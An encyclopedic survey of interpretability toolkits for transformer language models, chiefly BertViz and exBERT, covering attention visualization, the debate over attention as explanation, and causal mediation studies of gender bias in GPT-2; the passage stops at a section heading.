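# Visualization and analysis toolkits from NLP interpretability research, from BertViz to circuit-tracer

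## What the toolkits were built to look at

Interpretability toolkits are software for examining how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, released several open-source toolkits for transformer language models, which are neural networks that take in text and assign probabilities to words. BertViz, from 2019, draws lines between words to show which ones the model combines. Later libraries, such as TransformerLens, let researchers overwrite the model's internal numbers while it runs.

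Anyone who downloads an open model can print every number it computes, but these numbers are hard to interpret because even a short sentence produces many thousands of them, all unlabeled. A toolkit selects some of the numbers and arranges them so that a person can compare them with the text.

### One sentence on its way through a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a model designed at Google for machine translation. Later language models kept most of its parts. Given the words "The nurse said that", such a model has to predict the next one.

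A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 37,000 entries in the original English–German model). Common words like these four get a token each, while a rare word is split into several. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers learned in training. In the original transformer, the list had 512 numbers. At this stage, "nurse" has the same embedding in every sentence. The model also adds a pattern of numbers that depends on the token's position, so that later steps can use word order.

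The four vectors pass through a stack of layers, six in the original encoder and twelve in the smallest GPT-2. Each layer begins with attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head scores the tokens available to it, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), a post by one of the designers, gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A large weight on "river" lets the model build a new vector for "bank" that reflects a riverside rather than a financial institution. In the nurse sentence, a head might put a large weight on "nurse" when it updates the last token, "that", whose vector would then hold some information about who is speaking. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own learned parameters, and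 they can weight the same sentence quite differently.

A feed-forward block follows the attention heads and processes each token separately. In the original transformer, it expands the token's vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and compresses the result back to 512. Each of the 2,048 numbers is a neuron. A neuron might be large on words about medicine and zero elsewhere, but training doesn't require it to match a concept that a person would name.

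The heads and the feed-forward block each add their output to the token's existing vector. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state. By the upper layers, the hidden state of "that" can contain information from the whole phrase.

After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary against the final hidden state, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this prompt in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a study centred on GPT-2. They reported a probability of about 22.4% for "she" and 3.1% for "he".

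A gradient measures how much an output, such as the probability of "she", would change if some earlier number in the model changed by a tiny amount. Gradients are the only quantity on the list that the forward run does not produce, so software computes them by working backwards from the output, as it does during training. Several of the toolkits turn gradients into scores for the input words.

### BERT and GPT-2

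Most of the early toolkits worked with BERT, GPT-2 or both, and the same picture can mean different things for the two models.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT to fill in blanks. They selected 15% of the tokens at random, and the model had to recover the originals from the words on both sides. They replaced 80% of the selected tokens with a mask marker and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. They didn't mask every selected token because the marker doesn't appear when people later adapt the model to a real task. Because BERT was trained to fill in blanks, it has no natural way to continue "The nurse said that", but given "The nurse said that [blank] was tired", it can use both "nurse" and "was tired" to predict the missing word.

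OpenAI trained GPT-2, a scaled-up version of the earlier GPT, on 40 gigabytes of internet text to predict the next word from all the previous ones (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Devlin and colleagues had made the smaller of their two BERT models the same size as GPT for comparison, and they described the two architectures as nearly identical apart from which tokens each token can attend to.

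In GPT-2, "nurse" can draw only on "The" and itself, so its hidden state is the same whatever comes after it, whereas in BERT it changes with the rest of the sentence. An attention drawing for GPT-2 therefore has lines running only backwards, and a missing line to a later word doesn't show that the model ignores the relation between the two. Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2020) noted in *EXBERT* that this makes some grammatical links harder to find in GPT-2. For instance, a preposition cannot attend to its object because the object comes later.

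### The builders, and why 2019

The toolkits came out of a research community that was already analyzing language models before transformers became dominant. Belinkov and Glass (2018) surveyed this community's work in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* and found that much of it was about how neural networks capture the linguistic concepts that earlier NLP systems had commonly used as features.

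The community got its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, first held in October 2018 at EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences. The organizers, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, reported 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019). Many participants fed models carefully altered inputs or trained small classifiers to decode grammatical information from hidden states. Others redesigned networks to make them easier to explain, or tested them on simplified artificial languages. Visualizations of attention and word importance were also common. But only two of the submissions the organizers described examined attention inside the transformer, and the organizers remarked that little was yet known about why the new architecture worked so well.

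Software was usually published in the system demonstration track at EMNLP or ACL, the two main NLP conferences. A demonstration paper presents a working system with some examples of its use. Two attention visualizers appeared in the EMNLP track in 2017 and 2018, followed by BertViz in the ACL track in 2019 and exBERT at ACL in 2020. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes BertViz in six pages, with three example uses. Vig also had a paper on attention at BlackboxNLP that year. The demonstration format is good for showing that a tool runs and can turn up something interesting, but it leaves little room for testing whether users draw correct conclusions from the tool.

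By 2019, BERT had set new records on eleven language tasks, and Devlin and colleagues had released its code and trained models. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in February 2019 but released a small version with 117 million parameters, then one with 345 million in May. Before these releases, analysts had often trained a network for one task and then studied it. Now researchers in different laboratories could study the same two models and compare their findings.

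Models' internals also became much easier to access. The company Hugging Face built a library, described in *Transformers* (Wolf, Debut and colleagues, 2019), that loads BERT, GPT-2 and many other models through one interface. A user could fetch a model and run it in two lines of code, and by 2020 the library's public hub held 2,097 models from its users. Hugging Face also added features specifically for people studying the models' internals. Its documentation page *BERTology*, named after the nickname for this research, lists access to all hidden states, every head's attention weights, and the heads' outputs and gradients, which are most of the quantities in the walk-through above. A toolkit written for this interface could work on models its author had never tried. For example, Hoover and colleagues built exBERT on it, so exBERT's attention display could be used with any transformer in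 the library.

### What the forerunners passed on

The 2019 tools used several designs developed for earlier visual tools, which were each tied more closely to particular models or software.

Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis* for recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and update a hidden state after each word. They wanted to find out what the individual coordinates of that state respond to. The user selects a phrase, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold, and the tool picks out the coordinates that stay above it throughout the phrase. The user can also require that they be below the threshold just before or just after the phrase. LSTMVis then searches a large body of text for other stretches where the same coordinates exceed the threshold, and lists the 50 best matches with annotations such as parts of speech.

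In a model trained on Wall Street Journal text, selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only noun phrases. This suggested that the network had learned to distinguish phrase types, although it was trained only to predict the next word. Strobelt and colleagues wrote that the tool alone could not confirm or rule out this hypothesis. They then computed, outside the tool, the pattern of active coordinates for every noun and verb phrase in an annotated dataset, and found that the patterns did separate the two types. This second step makes the result credible, because a user who browses 50 matches for a phrase they chose can easily see a pattern that doesn't hold in general.

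The LSTMVis project reported that about 5,600 people visited its website in the first week. In 300 days, however, only around 10% of users tried the online demonstration, and most of those kept to the datasets from the introductory video.

An overlapping team applied the matching idea to machine translation in *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018), which divides translation into five stages: encoding the source sentence, decoding the words produced so far, attending from one to the other, predicting the next word, and searching among candidate translations. Its main example is a German sentence that should be translated as "The longest journeys begin, when it gets dark in the streets". The model left out "dark", the translation of *dunkel*.

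The user in this example finds the fault by ruling out one stage at a time. For the encoder, the tool searches 50,000 stored training sentences for the examples whose hidden states are closest to that of *dunkel*, and most of them use the word in the same sense. The decoder states have neighbours that lead on to "dark" or "darkness", and the attention line to *dunkel* is thick. At the prediction stage, "to" scores slightly higher than "dark". A good search should correct this, since the sentence with "dark" is more likely overall, but the search tree shows that "dark" was never on the short list of candidates. When the user clicks on "dark" to force it into the translation, the model completes the sentence correctly.

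Forcing the word shows that the rest of the model could produce the right translation, but it doesn't prove that the list was too short. Strobelt and colleagues called this the most likely cause and expected a longer list to fix the error, though the example doesn't include that test. Two people who had worked on Seq2Seq-Vis also co-wrote exBERT, which credits both older tools as the inspiration for its nearest-neighbour search.

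The third forerunner came with the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned as a "side benefit" that attention might make models more interpretable, and printed pictures of attention patterns in an appendix. Llion Jones, whom the paper credits with its visualizations, wrote an interactive display for Tensor2Tensor, Google's library for training transformers. It shows the sentence twice, draws lines from each token to the tokens it attends to, and overlays all of a layer's heads in different colours. BertViz began as an extension of this display.

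Uszkoreit's post shows how people interpreted such pictures at the time. It uses two sentences in which "it" refers first to an animal and then to a street. The model translated both correctly into French, where the two nouns have different genders. In one of the eight heads in one layer, most of the attention from "it" goes to the right noun each time. Uszkoreit thought the picture helped explain how the network had made the decision. But the picture shows a single head that somebody selected, and nobody had checked whether the translation would have gone wrong without that head.

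### Watching a number and changing it

Observing an activation means recording it and relating it to something else, such as the word being processed or its part of speech. Attention visualizations and neighbour searches both do this. Observation can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Intervening means replacing the activation during a run to see whether the output changes.

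Alishahi and colleagues described a result from the 2018 workshop that illustrates the problem. Two researchers trained classifiers to predict grammatical tags from the hidden states of recurrent networks, and the classifiers did quite well even on untrained networks with random parameters. An untrained network has learned no grammar, but its hidden states still preserve the identity of nearby words, and a classifier can learn to predict the tags from those words.

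Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied how a recurrent model keeps track of whether a verb should be singular or plural when other nouns stand between it and its subject, in *Under the Hood*, the workshop's best paper. They trained classifiers to read grammatical number off the model's activations. On the upper layer's hidden state, the classifiers were right about 90% of the time for sentences where the model went on to prefer the correct verb, but only 62% where it preferred the wrong one. They then nudged the hidden state just after the subject, in the direction that would make the classifier's answer correct, and let the model continue. Its accuracy on the verbs rose sharply, which is much better evidence than the earlier correlation that these activations play a part in the choice of verb.

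Vig and colleagues applied the same reasoning to single neurons and attention heads in transformers. They first replaced "The nurse said that" with "The man said that". The probability of "he" as the next word rose from 3.1% to 31.5% and that of "she" fell from 22.4% to 2.4%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" went from about 0.14 to 13.1. To find which parts of the model carry this effect, they kept "nurse" in the text but set one neuron to the value it has when the text contains "man". If the ratio moves towards "he", the effect of the word runs partly through that neuron. They could also switch the word to "man" while holding the neuron at its "nurse" value, to measure how much of the effect bypasses it. Much of the gender effect ran through relatively few components.

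Vig and colleagues took the method from causal mediation analysis, which medical researchers use to measure, for example, how much of a drug's effect comes from the aspirin patients take for the headaches it causes. Medical researchers have to compare groups because no patient can both take the drug and not take it, but a model can run on the same sentence repeatedly with a single number changed each time. The result still depends on which value the researcher puts in, and setting a neuron to an arbitrary number may push the model into a state that no real text would produce. They took their replacement from the model's own run on "man", which makes that less likely.

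## BertViz: drawing which words attend to which

Jesse Vig built BertViz at the Palo Alto Research Center by adapting Llion Jones's attention display to BERT and GPT-2. Jones's display shows one layer at a time, which gives no overview of a large model. BERT-Large has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so every input produces 384 attention patterns. Vig therefore added a view that shows all the heads at once and another that shows how a single head computes its attention weights.

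### Viewing one head or all of them

The attention-head view keeps Jones's layout of two copies of the text joined by coloured lines, with thicker lines for larger weights. The user picks a layer and one or more heads, and can select a token to see only the lines that start from it. BERT can take two sentences as one input, so the view also has a filter that shows only the lines from one sentence to the other.

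For the input "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", one head in GPT-2 sends each word's attention to the word before it, and another spreads it fairly evenly over the earlier words. Vig also found heads with more specific patterns, such as one that connects items in a list and one that connects an acronym to the words it stands for.

The model view shows every head as a thumbnail in a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. Only the overall shape of each drawing is visible at this size, but that is often enough to identify a type of head. Vig's example is paraphrase detection, which means deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning. Heads that connect the two sentences have cross-hatched thumbnails. For "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat lay on the rug", one such head in BERT is head 0 in layer 3 (counting from zero). The user can click on its thumbnail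 to see which words it pairs up. Vig used the general pretrained BERT, so the example shows how to find candidate heads quickly, but not whether a model trained on paraphrases would rely on them.

### How a head computes its weights

The neuron view traces the calculation inside one head. The head uses learned matrices to compute a query vector and a key vector from each token's current vector. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token it can attend to. In BertViz, "neuron" means a single coordinate of a query or key vector, not a neuron in the feed-forward block.

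The weight on token *j* is

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} e^{\,q \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where *q* is the query, *k_j* is the key of token *j*, *d* is the number of coordinates in each vector, and *N* is the number of tokens available. The dot product *q · k_j* multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. In BERT the sum runs over the whole text, and in GPT-2 it stops at the current token.

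Suppose that *d* = 4, the query is (2, 0, 1, 0), and three tokens are available:

| Token | Key | Coordinate products | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3, 2, 0) | (2, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0, 5) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 3 | (0, 4, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

The exponentials of 2, 1 and 0 are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, about 11.11, gives the weights. The column of coordinate products shows how each coordinate contributes to them. Token 2 has a 5 in its last coordinate and token 3 has a 4 in its second, but the query is zero in both places, so these large numbers don't affect the weights.

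The neuron view displays the query, the keys, their coordinate-by-coordinate products, the dot products and the final attention weights side by side. Positive values are blue and negative ones orange, with stronger colours for larger magnitudes. Each query and key vector in GPT-2 small has 64 coordinates, so the user looks for coloured bands that change from token to token.

Vig used this view on head 10 in layer 1 of GPT-2, where attention fades gradually with distance from the current token. Apart from the first token, the tokens had very similar queries, which suggests that the head mostly ignores what the words are. The products at a few coordinates fell steadily with distance and seemed to produce most of the fading. Vig suggested that altering these coordinates could make the head reach further back for a scientific text than for a children's story, but didn't try it.

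### The head that linked "She" to the nurse

The best-known BertViz example is about gender. Vig gave GPT-2 small the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by either "She" or "He", and let it continue with the most probable word at each step. After "She", it wrote "said, 'I'm not sure what you're talking about.'", which makes "She" the nurse. After "He", it wrote "asked her if she ever had a heart attack", which makes "He" the doctor.

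Vig then found a head whose pattern resembled coreference resolution, which means working out which person or thing a pronoun refers to. In this head, "She" attends strongly to "nurse", while "He" attends more to "doctor". Vig took this as a sign that the model may encode gender bias, and that this head might be a place to look for its source.

The continuations alone are evidence of the bias, at least for this one sentence. The picture suggests where in the model the bias might arise, but as with Uszkoreit's picture of "it", nobody had checked whether the output depended on this head. Vig was also choosing from 144 heads, which makes it easy to find one that seems to support a given explanation.

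### Measuring attention over many sentences

Computing the same quantity over many texts is one way to guard against picking a convenient example. Vig and Belinkov (2019) did this for GPT-2 small in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*. They sampled 100,000 sentences from English Wikipedia, which was not in GPT-2's training data, and used 10,000 of them for the measurements.

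For each head, they calculated the share of its attention that went to each part of speech. Head 0 of layer 9 gave nouns 43% of its attention, against an average of 21% over all heads. Thirteen of the 16 parts of speech received more than twice their average share from at least one head. The five heads with the largest shares on determiners, such as "the", were all in the first four layers, and the five with the largest shares on proper nouns were all in the last three.

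They also measured how much of the attention was between grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. This share was highest in the middle layers, which agreed with earlier studies that had trained classifiers on hidden states. But the head with the highest score, head 11 in layer 4, just attends to the previous token. Its score of 0.42 matches the 42% chance that two neighbouring tokens in this corpus are grammatically related. Someone who saw only the score, or only a few well-chosen sentences in BertViz, could easily conclude that this head tracks grammar.

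Vig and Belinkov separated such cases by measuring how much each head's pattern changed from sentence to sentence. Head 11 had a variability of 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, so its pattern depends almost entirely on position. Many heads in the early layers were also positional.

Attention spanned the greatest distances in the deepest layers, although heads in the same layer differed widely. Head 1 in layer 5, which connects words in repeated phrases, had the longest average distance, at 14.2 tokens.

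Finally, they searched all 100,000 sentences for the ones that produced the largest single attention weight in each head. For one head in the last layer, these were sentences where a comma follows a place name, as in "Marietta, Georgia". The comma attends to the town, which probably helps GPT-2 predict the state or country that comes next. These lists are better evidence than a sentence the researcher made up, but they show only where a head is most active. Most heads responded to several types of pattern.

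### Why so much attention goes to the first token

Vig and Belinkov excluded attention to the first token of each sentence from most of these measurements. That token received 57% of attention on average, and more than 97% in some heads.

BertViz had already made this visible. In its model view, many of GPT-2's thumbnails show every line converging on the first token. In an earlier paper on the tool, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, Vig (2019) interpreted this as a null pattern, which a head produces when the text doesn't contain what it responds to. Researchers now call a token that collects attention this way an attention sink.

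The formula above suggests why a model would need one. A head's weights always add up to 1, so it can't give every token zero weight. If the query matches none of three tokens and every dot product is 0, each token still gets a weight of one third, and the head mixes all three into its output. Suppose we add a first token whose key has a dot product of 12 with the query. Dividing by √4 gives 6, whose exponential is about 403, so the first token gets over 99% of the weight and the others get about 0.25% each. The head outputs a weighted average of another set of vectors, called value vectors, so if the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. In GPT-2 the first token is also the only one that every position can attend to, which makes it a convenient choice.

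A thick line to the first word is therefore poor evidence that it matters to the prediction. Lines to other words can mislead too, because BertViz draws the weights and leaves out the value vectors. A weight of 0.9 on a very short vector can contribute less than a weight of 0.1 on a long one. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, lists a proposal by Kobayashi and colleagues that corrects for this by accounting for the length of the transformed vectors.

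Vig suggested giving models a dedicated position for the null attention that otherwise goes to the first word. It wasn't clear that this would improve their performance, but it would make the drawings easier to interpret, because any attention to the first word would then relate to the word itself.

### Does attention explain a prediction?

While Vig was developing BertViz, other researchers were debating whether to use attention weights to explain a model's predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued against it. The experiments mostly used recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top, not BERT or any other transformer. These networks read a text in both directions, compute a hidden state for each word, and average the hidden states using the attention weights before giving an answer. The tasks included judging film reviews, answering questions about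 news stories, and recognizing diabetes from hospital discharge notes.

If attention shows which words matter, it should roughly agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared it with gradients, and with how much the output changed when they deleted each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, attention's average correlation was about 0.44 with gradients and 0.34 with deletion. When the model classified posts as baseball or hockey, the correlation with gradients was only 0.07 for one class. Gradients and deletion agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

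In simpler models that process each word separately before averaging, attention weights correlated much more strongly with gradients, at about 0.67 for film reviews. A likely reason is that a recurrent network's hidden state for a word also contains information from its neighbours, so a large weight on that position isn't necessarily a large weight on that word. Transformers mix information between tokens in every layer, so the same problem should affect attention drawings of BERT's upper layers, though Jain and Wallace didn't test this.

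Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output, even when the original weights had been concentrated on a few words. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the model had attended strongly to "waste". The search found weights that emphasized "was" instead, and the prediction was practically the same. They argued that it is misleading to present either set of weights as the reason for the prediction, since both are compatible with it. The main exception was patients whom the model classed as diabetic. For them, a few words are strong evidence, and moving attention away from those words did change the output.

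In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any model would produce them. The search was also bound to succeed often, because the output is a single number and the average film review has 179 tokens whose weights can vary.

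Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training models that had to weight every word equally. They scored the models with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. On one set of news articles, equal weights scored 0.960 and learned attention 0.964, so altering the attention there couldn't reveal much. The gap was larger on the diabetes notes, 0.706 against 0.775. They also retrained the same model from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights already varied a good deal between these runs, which made the differences Jain and Wallace had found there less striking.

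Next, they trained a single adversarial model for each task to reproduce the original model's predictions on every text while keeping its attention as different as possible. This test is fairer because the alternative weights come from a working model. They found such models, including one for film reviews that scored as well as the original with quite different attention, though the differences were less extreme than those from the text-by-text search.

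They then asked whether the weights were useful outside the model that had produced them. They gave them to a simple classifier that sees each word without its context, and measured its F1:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Sentence sentiment | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
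| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the classifier more than the weights it learned itself, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. The adversarial weights were much worse, except on anemia, where the adversarial model's attention had stayed closer to the original.

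Wiegreffe and Pinter disagree with Jain and Wallace less than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that a model can make the same predictions with different attention weights, and they warned against treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a decision. They defended a more limited use of attention, as an explanation that people find plausible and that reflects something the model has learned. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients aren't a definitive measure of importance either, and that a prediction may have several valid explanations. Neither paper directly shows that a heavily weighted word caused a particular prediction.

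Later work has mostly looked for better measures or narrower uses. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a test by Serrano and Smith, who removed words in order of importance to see how soon the model's decision flipped. Ranking words by attention combined with its gradient worked better than ranking by attention alone. Bastings and Filippova, whom *Order in the Court* cites, asked why researchers were trying to make attention faithful when saliency methods already existed for this purpose.

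*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reviews the dispute and notes that both original positions rest mainly on experiments. It cites 2022 work which found that the value of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task. It also cites a 2020 finding that attention in transformers follows syntactic structure, which makes it more suitable for describing a model's general behaviour than for explaining one output. Vig and Belinkov had used attention to describe general behaviour, and they acknowledged the doubts about individual predictions. The BertViz page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, now gives a similar warning that attention "does not necessarily provide a direct explanation for predictions". It refers users who want one to the saliency methods in two other toolkits, the Language Interpretability Tool and Ecco.

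### Testing the gender picture

In 2020, Vig returned to gender bias with a group that included Belinkov and Gehrmann. They used causal mediation analysis, described above with the nurse example, to measure how much individual heads contribute to the bias.

The analysis starts with the total effect of changing the text. This is the ratio of the anti-stereotypical to the stereotypical probability after the change, divided by the ratio before it, minus 1. Changing "nurse" to "man", where the ratio is the probability of "he" to that of "she", has a total effect of about 92.6. Across 2,873 prompts, made from 17 templates and 169 professions, the average total effect was 112 for GPT-2 small and 0.12 for a copy with random parameters, so the association comes from training.

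To test the attention heads, they used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". A likely continuation is "was caring" if "she" is the nurse, or "was screaming" if "she" is the farmer. They kept "she" in the text but replaced one head's attention weights from that word with the weights it computes when the word is "he". The resulting change in the odds of the two continuations is the head's indirect effect. This kind of swap between runs later became a standard tool called activation patching.

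A few heads in the middle layers of GPT-2 small had much larger effects than the rest. Swapping the weights of 10 heads had as much effect as swapping all 144. The selection procedure picks the heads that increase the effect most, and the first six it picked were all in layers 4 and 5. The remaining 134 heads may still be active, since many of them reduced the effect.

One of the three heads with the largest effects, head 10 in layer 5, attends directly to the person who fits the stereotype. Vig had already linked this head to coreference in 2019 by looking at a drawing of its attention. Of the other two heads, one attends to the person who doesn't fit the stereotype and the other to the words after the person who does. The earlier drawing didn't show the role of either. Clark and colleagues had also found a head in layer 5 of BERT that was good at predicting coreference.

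Vig and colleagues ran a similar analysis on "neurons", meaning the coordinates of the hidden state at the profession word. About 4% of these were enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and more than half of that 4% were in the embedding and the first layer. The separate effects of heads added up to within about 11% of the effect of changing them all together, but the separate effects of neurons in GPT-2 small added up to only 4.0, compared with a joint effect of 112.3. Testing neurons one at a time would therefore miss most of their combined effect.

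The effect of swapping the pronoun generally grew with model size, from 0.25 in GPT-2 small to 1.05 in the largest version. The researchers calculated these figures after removing the sentences where the effect went the wrong way and the weakest quarter of the others, which left 87 of 160 for GPT-2 small. Over all 160, its average effect was 0.115, less than half as large. The heads with the largest effects still overlapped considerably between the different versions of the data.

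Two other models that predict the next word, Transformer-XL and XLNet, showed the same concentration in a few heads. The results for BERT and its relatives were less clear. These models don't directly assign a probability to a continuation of several words, so the researchers had to choose a scoring method. In BERT-Large, the effect seemed concentrated in a few heads under one method and spread out under another.

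### Maintenance and supported models

BertViz still runs, though its development has slowed. The current release, 1.4.1, works in Jupyter and Colab notebooks. According to its PyPI page, the head and model views are compatible with most Hugging Face models, including translation models with a separate encoder and decoder. They also accept attention weights from other transformers if the user converts the weights to the same format.

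The neuron view supports only BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. It needs the query and key vectors, which Hugging Face's interface doesn't return, so BertViz includes modified copies of these three models. The views also become slow when the text is long or the model is large. A user can restrict the display to a few layers, but then has to know in advance which ones to look at.

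Ecosyste.ms' *BertViz* page, an automatic record of the code repository, dates the project to December 2018. When the service checked in April 2025, the code had last changed in August 2023, but a listing on the same page dates a more recent change to January 2026. About 8,000 GitHub users had bookmarked the project by June 2026, according to Gitpedia's *Bertviz* page.

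## exBERT: searching a corpus for similar words in context

A line in a BertViz drawing shows which token a head attends to, but not what information the head takes from it, because each token's vector also picks up information from the rest of the sentence. Hoover and colleagues warned that interpreting attention without examining these vectors can lead to mistakes, and so can explaining a prediction by attention alone. Their tool, exBERT, therefore adds a search to the attention display. When the user clicks on a token, exBERT finds the words in a reference text with the most similar vectors at the same layer. If nearly all of these words are verbs, the token's vector probably encodes that a verb belongs in that position.

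In exBERT, unlike in BertViz, the user can also replace a word with BERT's mask token and see how the attention lines change, or hover over a token to see what the model predicts at that position.

### How the search works

Preparing a reference corpus starts with spaCy, a language-processing library that labels each word with its part of speech, entity type (such as person or place) and dependency (its grammatical relation to another word, such as direct object of a verb). The model then processes the corpus, and exBERT stores every token's hidden state at every layer. Most of the published examples search *The Wizard of Oz*.

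exBERT compares the selected token's vector *u* with each stored vector *v* by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. exBERT lists the 50 most similar tokens in their original sentences. One histogram counts their labels, and another counts the labels of the tokens they attend to most. For GPT-2, exBERT summarizes the word after each match instead, because GPT-2 uses its vectors to predict the next word.

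A hidden state combines the outputs of all the heads, so this search can't isolate a single head. Hoover and colleagues therefore store a second vector for each token, called the context embedding. They take each head's output before the layer mixes the heads' outputs, scale it to length 1, and join the results end to end. In the smaller BERT, 12 heads with 64 numbers each give a vector of 768 numbers.

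To search by head 3 alone, exBERT sets the query's other 11 blocks to zero. Zeros add nothing to the dot product, and every stored vector has the same length, √12, so only head 3 affects the ranking. If the user selects several heads, exBERT ranks results by the sum of those heads' similarities. Unlike an attention drawing, this search also reflects the content that a head moves.

### Clark and colleagues' study of BERT's heads

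Hoover and colleagues tried to reproduce some findings from *What Does BERT Look At?*, a larger study in which Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined all 144 heads of the smaller BERT. Clark's team treated each head as a classifier that needs no further training and, given a word, outputs the other word that receives the most attention. They compared these outputs with grammatical annotations of *Wall Street Journal* text, and with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. The table gives the best head for several relations, written as layer and head number.

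| Relation | Best head | Head's accuracy (%) | Best fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and its noun | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and its verb | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Auxiliary and its verb | 4-10 | 81.1 | 71.5 |
| Preposition and its object | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifying another noun | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject and its verb | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |

The last column separates heads that track grammar from heads that could succeed by position alone. Head 4-10 gets 70.4% of noun modifiers right, but so does a rule that picks the next word. No head did well across all grammatical relations. The best one scored 34.5%, compared with 26.3% for the fixed-distance rule.

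Clark and colleagues then trained a small classifier on standard word vectors and the attention weights of all the heads. It found the right grammatical parent for 77% of words. A network that used word vectors and distances but no attention reached 58%, so the heads jointly contain a good deal of grammatical information. For coreference, head 5-4 picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for choosing the nearest mention with the same main word and 69% for a rule-based system.

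Clark and colleagues also found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator marker that BERT adds to its input. From layer 5 onwards, gradients indicated that changing this attention would barely affect the output. The marker seems to play the same role in BERT as the first token does in GPT-2. exBERT has a switch that hides such markers and rescales the remaining attention weights.

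### What exBERT reproduced

Hoover and colleagues masked "escape" in a sentence about a girl who runs to a pub "to escape the din of her city". In head 5-3, the masked position attended to "to", which spaCy labels as an auxiliary. A search by this head returned verbs that attended mainly to auxiliaries. Head 7-5 connected prepositions with their objects, and a search for "in" over part of Wikipedia found many more cases. In head 5-5, "she" and "her" both attended strongly to "Kim". The corpus had no coreference labels, so searching it couldn't show whether this head resolves pronouns in general.

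These heads track the same kinds of relations as the heads Clark and colleagues found, but they are different heads. Clark and colleagues' best heads were 4-10 for auxiliaries and 9-6 for objects of prepositions, and the gaps are too large to be explained by different numbering. BERT may have several heads for one relation. However, exBERT gives no accuracy figures, so head 7-5 might be as accurate as 9-6 or much less accurate.

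The first version of the paper, from 2019, contains an example that is easy to over-interpret. Hoover and colleagues searched for "of", from the same sentence, using a head in layer 2 that attends to the next word. The head did this in all 50 matches, and the next word was often a possessive such as "his". They concluded that the head had learned to look for possessives after prepositions. But the next word in the query was "her", so a head that simply copies information from the next word would output something like "her", and a search for similar outputs would return other possessives.

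They also followed the masked "escape" through BERT's layers. At layer 1, the nearest matches were mostly punctuation and determiners, which are common in any English text, so the vector held no useful information about the missing word. In the 2020 paper, the matches still didn't indicate a verb at layer 6, but they did at layer 9. The context embeddings matched verbs much earlier, which suggests that the heads gather the information before it dominates the hidden state. The exact layer isn't a firm finding about BERT, because the hidden state matched verbs by layer 6 in the 2019 version and both versions rely on a single sentence.

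### The nurse and the doctor

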